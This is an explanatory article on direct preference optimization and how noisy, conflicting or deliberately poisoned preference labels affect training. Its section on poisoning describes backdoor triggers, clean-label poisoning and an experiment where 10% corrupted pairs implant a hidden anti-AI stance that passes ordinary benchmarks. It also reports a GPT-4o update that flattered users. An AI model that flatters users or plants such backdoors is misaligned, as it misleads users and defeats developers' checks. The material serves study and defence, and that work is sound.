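# Direct preference optimization with noisy, conflicting and poisoned preference data

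## How direct preference training works and how its data can go wrong

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then raises the model's odds of writing the better one. Developers apply DPO after the model has learned language from a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the standard way to train on such comparisons. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better. For example, when GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred DPO's output to a human-written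 summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF.

DPO became popular among developers of open models. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO or a close variant. Lambert thinks most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods that can reach higher peak performance, and that the exact algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

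### Preference pairs and where they come from

Direct preference optimization trains on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators on each. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One answer works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and mostly says that the choice depends on personal preference.

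Paid annotators supplied most of the early pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic built a dataset that researchers still use. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked one. Anthropic did not filter workers by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's, and at an early stage roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. Workers also recorded how strong each preference was, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, regardless of strength. In the part of the collection meant to expose harmful behaviour, workers picked the *more harmful* reply, so reading those picks as "better" would invert that whole part of the dataset.

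In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them, so misreading one answer can add up to eight wrong labels to the data.

Lambert notes that strong language models, rather than people, now label most preference data, a practice that the UltraFeedback dataset made popular in 2023. Some DPO recipes use no judge and instead take the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better.

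Users are another source. In April 2025 OpenAI added a training signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to an update of its GPT-4o model. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified this behaviour. OpenAI used the signal for reinforcement learning, not DPO, but such clicks can also determine which of two answers is labelled as chosen in DPO data.

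Many developers don't collect their own preference data. Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, and did so themselves with Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues. Developers who train on a public dataset have usually never met the labellers and can learn little about the labelling from the file. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source implementation, specifies records made of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The format has no field for who made the choice, how sure they were, or why they made it.

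### From a preference to a loss

To train on such records, DPO needs an assumption that connects labels to quality. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

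Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

RLHF uses this model in two stages. First the developers train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number, so that its scores reproduce the annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. Then the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. The whole second stage pursues one objective:

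maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from π₀, and is the average of log(π / π₀) over answers that π generates. The constant β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

DPO reaches the same objective without the reward model and without the reinforcement learning. The derivation takes a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimization of the average of log(π / π₀) − r/β. Apart from a term that does not involve π, that average is itself a KL divergence, between π and the distribution on the right-hand side below. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible model is

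π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the best model is the reference model with the probability of each answer scaled up according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice, and for a direct method that looks like a dead end. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it reads

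r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z term is identical in both, so it cancels. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability of the observed label is then σ(m), with

m = β · ( log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

Fitting the model to the labels by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair, which training averages over the dataset:

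loss = −log σ(m)

The quantity m is the margin. It equals β times the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. Invented but plausible figures for the necklace pair, with the short answer as chosen, show how it behaves:

| | Log-probability, short answer (chosen) | Log-probability, long answer (rejected) | Log-odds, chosen over rejected |
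|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −50 | −300 | 250 |
| Model in training | −47 | −307 | 260 |

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so m = 0, σ(m) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. In the table, the log-odds have risen by 10, so with β = 0.1 the margin m is 1, the model's implied probability for the label is 73%, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The long answer starts out far less probable because it is long, but the comparison with the reference model cancels that difference.

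The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −55 and −315 would give the same margin of 1, although the chosen answer would then be less likely than before training. Lambert shows a real run in which the margin widens while the chosen answer's probability gradually falls, and Hugging Face's manual describes suppressing rejected answers as the typical way DPO lowers its loss.

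A larger β lets the model satisfy a label with a smaller change in log-odds. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a change of 10 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. At β = 0.5, the same margin requires a change of 2, which multiplies the odds by about seven. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the two limits of the formula for the best model. As β approaches zero, all probability goes to the answer with the highest reward, and as β grows without bound, the model stays at the reference.

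The reference model is normally the supervised fine-tuned model. No such model was available for Anthropic's dialogues, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the chosen answers alone. With this set-up, a mislabelled pair affects training twice, first when the model learns to imitate the wrongly chosen answer and again when it learns from the comparison.

DPO has fewer steps between the preference labels and the finished model than the two-stage pipeline. In the two-stage pipeline, a team can test the reward model on held-out comparisons before using it to train the language model, and the reinforcement-learning stage uses newly generated answers. DPO trains the language model directly on a fixed set of answers, and its loss assumes that every label was sampled from a single Bradley–Terry model with one reward function.

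### Four histories behind one record

Suppose a training file lists the short answer in the necklace pair as chosen and the long one as rejected. Several different events could have produced that record.

The annotator may have made a mistake, such as preferring the long answer but clicking on the wrong side, or skimming it and missing the useful part. Researchers, including Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, usually model such mistakes by taking the true preference and swapping the two answers with a fixed probability ε, the flip rate, between zero and one half. Losses that correct for noise take ε as an input. This model flips obvious comparisons as often as close ones, but real mistakes are less evenly spread. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were not expected to check facts, often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, and an error like that favors the same kind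 of reply every time.

Or the two answers may have seemed about equally good, and the annotator had to pick one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. Pairs of similar answers have no clear right label, and they are common because both answers often come from the same model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons to about 65% for the weakest on the hardest. These labels can hardly be called wrong, since under the Bradley–Terry model a reward gap of 0.2 means that annotators will choose the lower-reward answer 45% of the time without making a mistake.

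The disagreement over the necklace prompt was about taste. Zhang and colleagues use the pair to illustrate verbosity, one of ten causes of disagreement they identify. Someone who wants a quick reply picks the short answer, someone who wants help deciding picks the long one, and each would make the same choice again. When opposite labels on the same comparison reflect different values or needs, as they do here, they are conflicting preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined came from response style or underspecified prompts, which undercuts the common practice of treating disagreement as noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn the systematic kind.

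The last possibility is that the annotator thought the long answer was better but deliberately marked the short one, perhaps to make the trained model give dismissive answers to questions about jewellery. Anyone who publishes or edits the file could do the same by swapping the two answers.

In all four cases, the file holds the same three pieces of text and the pair has the same DPO loss. Collecting more labels only partly helps. If nine more annotators prefer the long answer, the first label was probably a slip, but it could also reflect a rare taste or sabotage. If they split evenly, the pair may be a near-tie, or two groups may hold firm, opposite views. Distinguishing these would require asking the same people again and recording who gave which answer. Even then, a careful saboteur can be as consistent as an honest annotator with unusual tastes.

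### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. For example, an attacker could make a model terse on every subject by marking the short answer as chosen in thousands of pairs across all subjects, but users would soon notice. Poisoning can also implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. If the attacker corrupts only the pairs about jewellery, that subject becomes the trigger, and the model behaves normally on other subjects. *GREAT* (2025), a study of backdoors in RLHF, surveys earlier designs whose triggers range from rare tokens to natural phrases, syntax and style. In clean-label poisoning, an attacker who can also write prompts or answers builds pairs whose labels are correct on inspection but whose text causes the damage.

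*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a DPO experiment in which 10% of the preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data were corrupted. The trigger was the subject of artificial intelligence, and the implanted behaviour was a negative stance towards AI that the user had not asked for. After DPO, the share of poisoned training pairs on which the model favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for a Pythia model and from 1.3% to 99.6% for a Qwen model. Both models still improved on the ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness benchmark, so a developer who checked only that score would have thought the run had succeeded.

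The attack worked less often on new prompts than those percentages suggest. The researchers tentatively attribute this to DPO's training on the margin. DPO rewards the model for ranking the attacker's answer above the alternative, and a model can learn that ranking without becoming very likely to generate such an answer.

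## What a wrong label does during training

Training lowers the DPO loss in many small steps. At each step, every pair in the current batch pulls on the model's parameters, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of that pull. For one pair it is

gradient = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) )

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each pair pushes the model to make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The weight σ(−m) scales this update. The margin m is zero before training, so the weight starts at 0.5. The weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows and rises towards one if the margin turns negative, which happens when other pairs have moved the model towards the answer that this label rejects.

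DPO's weighting shifts training from pairs the model has already learned to pairs it still gets wrong, which is what a developer wants when the labels are correct. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version of the method without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

As the model improves, wrongly labelled pairs gain weight relative to correctly labelled ones. Suppose the model has correctly learned to favour the better answer by a margin of 2. If the label is right, the pair has m = 2 and a weight of 0.12. If the label is flipped, the pair has m = −2 and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. The ratio between the two weights is e^m, where m is the margin under the correct label, so it grows from 1 at the start of training to 20 once the model favours the better answer by 3. If one in ten pairs at a margin of 2 has a flipped label, the flipped pairs supply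 about 45% of the total weight.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting aggressive and risky, because a model that disagrees with a label may be right. The weight depends only on how strongly the model disagrees with the label, so a correctly labelled pair that the model has misjudged by 2 gets the same 0.88 as a mislabelled pair that it has judged correctly by 2. Mislabelled pairs are among the hardest examples, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds a theorem that hard examples come to dominate the gradient when many pairs share one set of parameters.

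### What random flips do on average

Flipped pairs get heavy weight in training, but that doesn't mean the model learns to prefer the worse answer. Suppose annotators would choose the better of two answers 90% of the time, and one label in ten is then flipped at random. The better answer is still labeled "chosen" in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. In general, if the true preference probability is P and each label is flipped with probability ε, the preference probability in the data is P + (1 − 2P)ε. Liang and colleagues prove that an ideally trained DPO model reproduces this probability.

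The ideal margin is where the two pulls balance, so 0.82 · σ(−m) = 0.18 · σ(m), which gives m = log(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52. Without flips, the ideal margin would be log(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. The table shows the same calculation for other flip rates, and for a closer comparison in which only 60% of annotators would choose the better answer.

| Flip rate ε | Observed preference (true 90%) | Ideal margin | Observed preference (true 60%) | Ideal margin |
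|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The margin shrinks but stays positive until the labels are random, so the ideal model still favours the better answer. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that if the learned rewards rank all answers correctly, the trained model gets a higher true reward on average than the reference model, however distorted the sizes of the learned rewards are.

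Flipped labels still greatly weaken the preference that the model learns. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the ideal model's odds of choosing the better answer, which multiplies the reference model's odds by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If 90% of clean labels favor the better answer and β = 0.1, this factor is about 3.5 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces it to about 3.8 million. Losses such as rDPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, are designed to correct for this reduction when the flip rate is known.

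These results describe averages over unlimited data. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated learning from 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. In their simplified model, each comparison has a list of numerical features, and the true preference depends on a weighted sum of them. DPO has to estimate the weights, and it can get their overall size or their direction wrong. Its relative error, which counts both, rose from 0.16 with no flipped labels to 0.87 with 40% flipped. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the estimated direction was off by about 22 degrees, compared with 9 degrees with correct labels. Methods designed for noise removed much of the error in size but hardly any of the error in direction. In this set-up, random flips make the estimated direction less certain without biasing it, and only more data reduces that uncertainty.

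### One label per pair

Most preference datasets have a single label for each pair, so a flipped pair has no correct labels to balance the wrong one. Its observed preference is 100% for the wrong answer, and its loss keeps falling as the model moves further in the wrong direction. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice as a certain preference. According to *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, DPO's ideal margin for a pair is finite when the pair's labels are noisy and infinite when they are not, so a pair whose only label is flipped lacks the limit that noise would otherwise provide.

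The correction for a flipped label has to come from other pairs. A flipped pair about necklaces affects the same parameters as correctly labelled pairs about bracelets and watches. As long as the model learns only what these pairs have in common, the correct majority outweighs the flipped pair. But a large model that sees the data repeatedly can also memorize details peculiar to one pair. It can then fit the wrong label without changing its behaviour on the other pairs much, so they no longer cancel the flip.

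Research on other kinds of network gives an idea of when a model starts to memorize wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained small classifiers on data with 20% to 80% corrupted labels. With 20% corruption, the network still predicted the correct class for 96% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data (epochs). Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs the network reproduced at least 96% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new examples peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then declined.

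Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster from the first epochs. These networks were trained on the whole dataset at every step, and the paper suggests that each wrong label then gave a larger training signal than each correct one. DPO's weight produces a similar imbalance only after the model has learned something, because all weights are equal at the start.

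DPO runs are usually short, often one to three epochs, and evidence suggests that they stop before the model memorizes much. Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues and tracked the pairs in which the reference model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, one of them, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, had reversed fewer than 10% of these rankings. It reversed substantially more only long after it had begun to overfit.

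The necklace pair shows why reversals are rare. In the invented figures used earlier, the reference model's log-odds favour the short answer by 250. If a flipped label marks the long answer as chosen, training has to shift the log-odds by more than 250 before the model finds the long answer more probable. At β = 0.1, a shift of 250 corresponds to a margin of 25 and a loss of about 10⁻¹¹ on that pair. A gap this large makes it hard for any label, wrong or correct, to reverse the ranking. This protects only partially against wrong labels, because a flipped pair can still shift the model's probabilities and its answers to other prompts without reversing any ranking.

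Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on about 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with up to 30% of the labels randomly flipped. They measured how often the model agreed with correct labels on held-out pairs. With clean training labels, accuracy rose from 64.7% after one epoch to 66.7% after two. With 30% flipped, it fell from 65.9% to 65.3%. The second epoch helped only when the labels were clean, as one would expect if the model had started to memorize, though the differences are small.

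### When the error stays near zero

Most theory about noisy labels describes a model that has finished minimizing its loss. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, instead analysed the early steps, on the grounds that developers stop fine-tuning early to avoid overfitting. Their results cover DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same margin. IPO's loss is the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, and SLiC's falls linearly to zero at a margin of 1.

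The analysis covers two kinds of noise. In ε-mislabelled data, every label flips with the same probability ε. In ω-uncertain data, the annotator chooses the better answer with probability σ(reward gap / ω), so close comparisons are labelled wrongly more often than obvious ones, and a larger ω moves this probability closer to 1/2. The theorem is for ε-mislabelled data, but it extends to ω-uncertain data with an equivalent flip rate and small corrections.

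The set-up is simple. Each prompt becomes a vector of d numbers, its embedding, and there are only two possible answers, each a single token. For half of the prompts one answer is correct, and for the other half the other is. The embeddings of each half cluster around their own mean direction, with a concentration γ that is higher for tighter clusters. Error means the share of new pairs on which the trained model has a margin of zero or below. With N training pairs, the theorem states that, with high probability,

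if ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N), then error ≤ c · exp(−d · γ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here c is a constant, and C depends on how far apart the clusters are. The bound on the error does not contain ε. For γ = 1 and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the width in Llama models, the exponent is about −273, so the error is practically zero for any flip rate up to the limit. The limit approaches one half as N grows.

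The proof explains how this fits with the sevenfold weight. At the first step every margin is zero, so flipped and correct pairs have the same weight. The first update points along the average of the embeddings, each with a sign given by its label. Random flips shrink that average by a factor of 1 − 2ε but don't change its direction, apart from sampling error. Im and Li then show that the boundary between the two answers stays close to this first direction for a limited time, and training ends before the extra weight on flipped pairs can turn it far.

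The amount of data matters because of sampling error. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Raising the flip rate ε from 10% to 40% multiplies this expression by 16, and halving the concentration γ multiplies it by four. Close to ε = 1/2, the guarantee no longer holds, and the expected error rises almost linearly to one half.

The formal conditions are much stricter than the phrase "well separated" suggests. If 2φ is the angle between the two clusters' mean directions, the theorem requires cos φ to be below 1/5 and tan φ to be at most √(log N). Together, these mean that the angle must be at least about 157 degrees and that N must exceed 26 billion pairs, far more than any preference dataset contains. The theorem helps identify which quantities matter, but experiments are needed to tell whether the pattern appears at ordinary dataset sizes.

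Im and Li's experiments suggest that it does. They first used 200 to 2,000 artificial examples drawn from such clusters. Accuracy stayed nearly flat at low flip rates when the clusters were tight, and fell earlier when the clusters were loose or there were few examples. They then fine-tuned all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters for two epochs at β = 0.1, with DPO, IPO and SLiC. For this they used Anthropic's sets of statements that test whether a model has a given trait, because these have cleaner labels than Anthropic's dialogues. They tested two traits. For a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents who cannot communicate), the embeddings for and against the trait lie far apart, and accuracy held steady until the flip rate was high. For a desire to remove safety precautions, the embeddings lie closer together, and accuracy began to fall almost linearly at a lower flip rate.

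All three losses followed this pattern, even though they weight misjudged pairs very differently. This supports the argument from the early steps, when those weights are still similar. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separated the statements best and was the most robust, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B was worst on both counts. But the task is close to yes-or-no classification, with answers of a few tokens, so we can't infer from these results how noise affects the quality of longer text.

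### How fast the answers get worse

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) was an early systematic study of that quality. The researchers ran DPO on T5-Large (770 million parameters) for summarization and dialogue. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the ground truth, using them to label the better of two answers before corrupting the labels, and later to evaluate the trained model's output. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's.

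Below 30% noise, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still beat the model it started from more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse. Random flips, labels that were wrong more often on close comparisons, and labels from an inaccurate reward model did about equal harm at the same noise rate, with no significant difference between them. Raising β to hold the model closer to the reference model did not help, and sometimes hurt.

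Later papers often quote only the steepest part of this curve. Liang and colleagues, for instance, write that a 10% increase in noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%, but don't mention that this happened only above 40% noise.

The curve has the opposite shape to the ideal margin, which in the table above loses most over the first ten points of noise and least over the last ten. Sampling error is one explanation, since the model still learns the right direction while the signal is strong and loses it only when 1 − 2ε becomes small. The choice of measure may also contribute, because a model that easily beats its starting point can get somewhat worse and still win most comparisons.

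In their later language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues used a harder opponent, a model given the same DPO training with clean labels, so a score of 50% means the flipped labels did no harm. DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, so here even 10% noise did noticeable harm.

### Ranking answers and writing them

In the run where DPO's win rate fell from 50% to 34.5%, its accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 66.7% to 65.3%. The same models therefore look much more tolerant of noise when judged by held-out accuracy than by win rate.

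Shrinkage of the margin probably explains why random label flips affect the text a model writes more than its accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which random flips mostly leave unchanged. The text depends on how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model, and flips reduce that movement. The results for cDPO, which smooths labels and so shrinks the ideal margin further, are consistent with this explanation. Of the methods that Luo and colleagues tested on flipped labels, cDPO had the highest average accuracy and the lowest average win rate.

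Wrong labels can lower accuracy. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that cDPO's accuracy fell from 63.5% with no added noise to 55.3% with 40% noise. Ranking accuracy and win rate can also diverge when labels are unaltered. Chen and colleagues found that both rose early in training, while the model was still close to the reference model. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

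The results showing that DPO tolerates flipped labels also depend on the flips being unrelated to the content of the answers. Luo and colleagues ran a second simulation in which flips clustered on comparisons with a particular feature unrelated to the true preference, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers were biased towards replies with web links. When the features had a skewed distribution, these flips pulled DPO's estimate towards the irrelevant feature. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimated direction was off by 58 degrees, and none of the correction methods they tested recovered the true direction. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can try to create this kind of bias.

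## How much error and disagreement preference datasets contain

To apply these results to a real dataset, a developer needs to know its flip rate ε. Researchers know ε when they corrupt the labels themselves, but there is no set of known correct labels for Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. Most published noise rates therefore measure disagreement between two annotators, between an annotator and an AI judge, or between a label and a reward model's score.

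### Why a disagreement rate is not an error rate

Annotator errors, differing tastes and close comparisons can all produce an agreement rate of about 75%, so agreement alone does not determine the error rate. If two annotators each err independently on 15% of pairs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. Two annotators who never make a mistake but have opposite tastes on a quarter of the pairs agree 75% of the time. Honest annotators also agree 74.5% of the time if every pair is close enough that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer has an 85% chance of being chosen.

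If three annotators each make independent errors 15% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 6% of the time. But when annotators disagree because they have opposite tastes, voting just selects the more common taste.

The disagreement rate can also understate the error rate. If a confident tone misleads two annotators on the same 20% of pairs and they label the rest correctly, their disagreement rate is zero even though 20% of their labels are wrong.

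*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes agreement rates from the original dataset papers of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers and 72.6% among OpenAI's training labellers. Liang and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of Reddit summaries, using 200 pairs for people and 1,000 for AI models. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they interpreted as 25–45% noise. The last column below shows the error rate that would produce each figure if both parties had the same taste and erred independently and equally often.

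| Comparison | Agreement | Disagreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 37% | 25% |
| OpenAI's labellers | 73% | 27% | 16% |
| Liang and colleagues, lowest | 57% | 43% | 31% |
| Liang and colleagues, highest | 76% | 24% | 14% |

Even if all disagreement is error, the error rate is well below the disagreement rate, because a mistake by either party can cause a disagreement.

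Agreement also depends on whether annotators may call a tie. In the human evaluation for *RRHF* (2023), a paper on another preference-training method, reviewers gave the same verdict on 57.7% of the 30 pairs they shared and opposite verdicts on 15.6%. For the remaining quarter, presumably one reviewer called a tie and the other did not. When annotators have to pick a winner, some of those ties become contradictions.

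### Where "20–40% noise" comes from

Papers on robust preference training often state that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. The figure goes back at least to April 2024, when Gao and colleagues used it in the study of noise and win rates described earlier. They call a preference noisy if it differs from the ground truth, such as an expert's choice, and support the range with rates from six earlier papers. These include 19–37% for people and 15–34% for AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and 21–37% for reward models across four datasets.

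These rates appear to be an agreement rate or an accuracy subtracted from one. If so, human labels are used as the correct answers in the table's rate for a reward model, but are counted as the source of noise in its rate for crowdworkers. Pairs on which people disagree because their tastes differ raise the reported noise rate in both cases.

Liang and colleagues repeat the 20–40% range with seven citations, but most of these are not independent of Gao and colleagues. One is Gao and colleagues' paper, and at least four others are papers from its table. Liang and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues for a noise rate of 20–30%, and use that rate to explain why discarding 20% of the pairs works well in their method.

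*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still groups annotator disagreement, ambiguity and labelling errors together as sources of noise. Its mathematics models random label flips separately from uncertainty about close comparisons, but both models assume a single true reward, so neither can represent two groups with different tastes.

### Are a quarter of Anthropic's labels wrong?

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") have a reputation for being more than 25% mislabelled, but two studies that arrived at about that number by different methods did not establish that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

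Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the data each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means the rejected answer scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label. Wang and colleagues wrote only that these pairs "may have incorrect preference labels".

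They then sorted the validation pairs by this average and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The labels on the lowest-scoring pairs are therefore highly suspect. The evidence of mislabeling is weaker for pairs near zero, where GPT-4 agreed with about half the labels, and many of the 25% may be among them.

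Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than chance, and flipping their labels fixed this. This is weaker evidence that the labels were wrong than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had selected those pairs for contradicting the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained on them should learn the reverse pattern. A minority with consistent but unusual tastes would produce the same result.

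Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared preference labels with the preferences of eight public reward models. None of the models agreed with the label on 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed on another 18.7%. These two groups make up the "over 25%". All eight agreed with the label on only 37% of pairs. In one pair where none agreed, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer advises the user to talk to the dog and let it say what it needs, while the rejected answer suggests a dog bed, a pillow and toys.

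Three annotators then re-examined 160 pairs, 40 from each level of agreement, and could answer that both replies were good or both were bad. Among the pairs where all eight models and most of the annotators opposed the original label, 64% were clear mistakes. If that share held for the whole 7.1%, clear mistakes of this kind would make up about 4.6% of the dataset. Among pairs where the three annotators disagreed, only 2% were clear mistakes. The main causes of disagreement in those pairs were different thresholds for what counts as helpful or harmless (37%), different criteria (29%) and subjective questions (28%).

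In many pairs, neither reply was good. The models mostly disagreed with the label on 39% of the harmlessness pairs, compared with 21% of the helpfulness pairs, and the annotators often marked harmlessness pairs as "both bad". In one such pair, the user asks for help robbing a neighbour and both replies provide it.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), a later benchmark, compared flipping flagged labels with deleting the flagged pairs, training Llama3-8B with DPO on the resulting data. Flipping should help more than deleting if the flagged label is wrong, because it creates a correct label, but it does damage if the label was right or the pair is a near-tie. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the trained models' answers. The model trained on uncleaned HH-RLHF scored 6.00.

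| Method of flagging labels in HH-RLHF | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models trained on HH-RLHF | 6.33 | 5.25 |
| All six outside reward models oppose the label | 6.28 | 6.84 |
| Most of the six oppose the label | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| GPT-4o opposes the label | 6.11 | 5.77 |

Flipping labels beat removing pairs only when the outside models unanimously disagreed with the label. This fits the human re-check, in which unanimous disagreement identified many real mistakes and a bare majority added more doubtful cases. Flipping the pairs flagged by Wang and colleagues' method made the model worse than no cleaning. On the other three datasets in the benchmark, flipping on a majority vote also lowered the score, while removal raised it. The outside models and the reward model used for scoring may favour similar responses, which would give the voting methods an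 advantage.

Reward models are also unreliable for checking preference labels. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 relabel each HH-RLHF pair four times and kept the pairs that received the same label at least three times. They also discarded pairs whose chosen answer was toxic, which removes some correctly labelled pairs because a toxic answer can still be the better of the two. On the resulting mixed test set, the accuracy of ten reward models ranged from 46% to 80%.

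### What annotators disagree about

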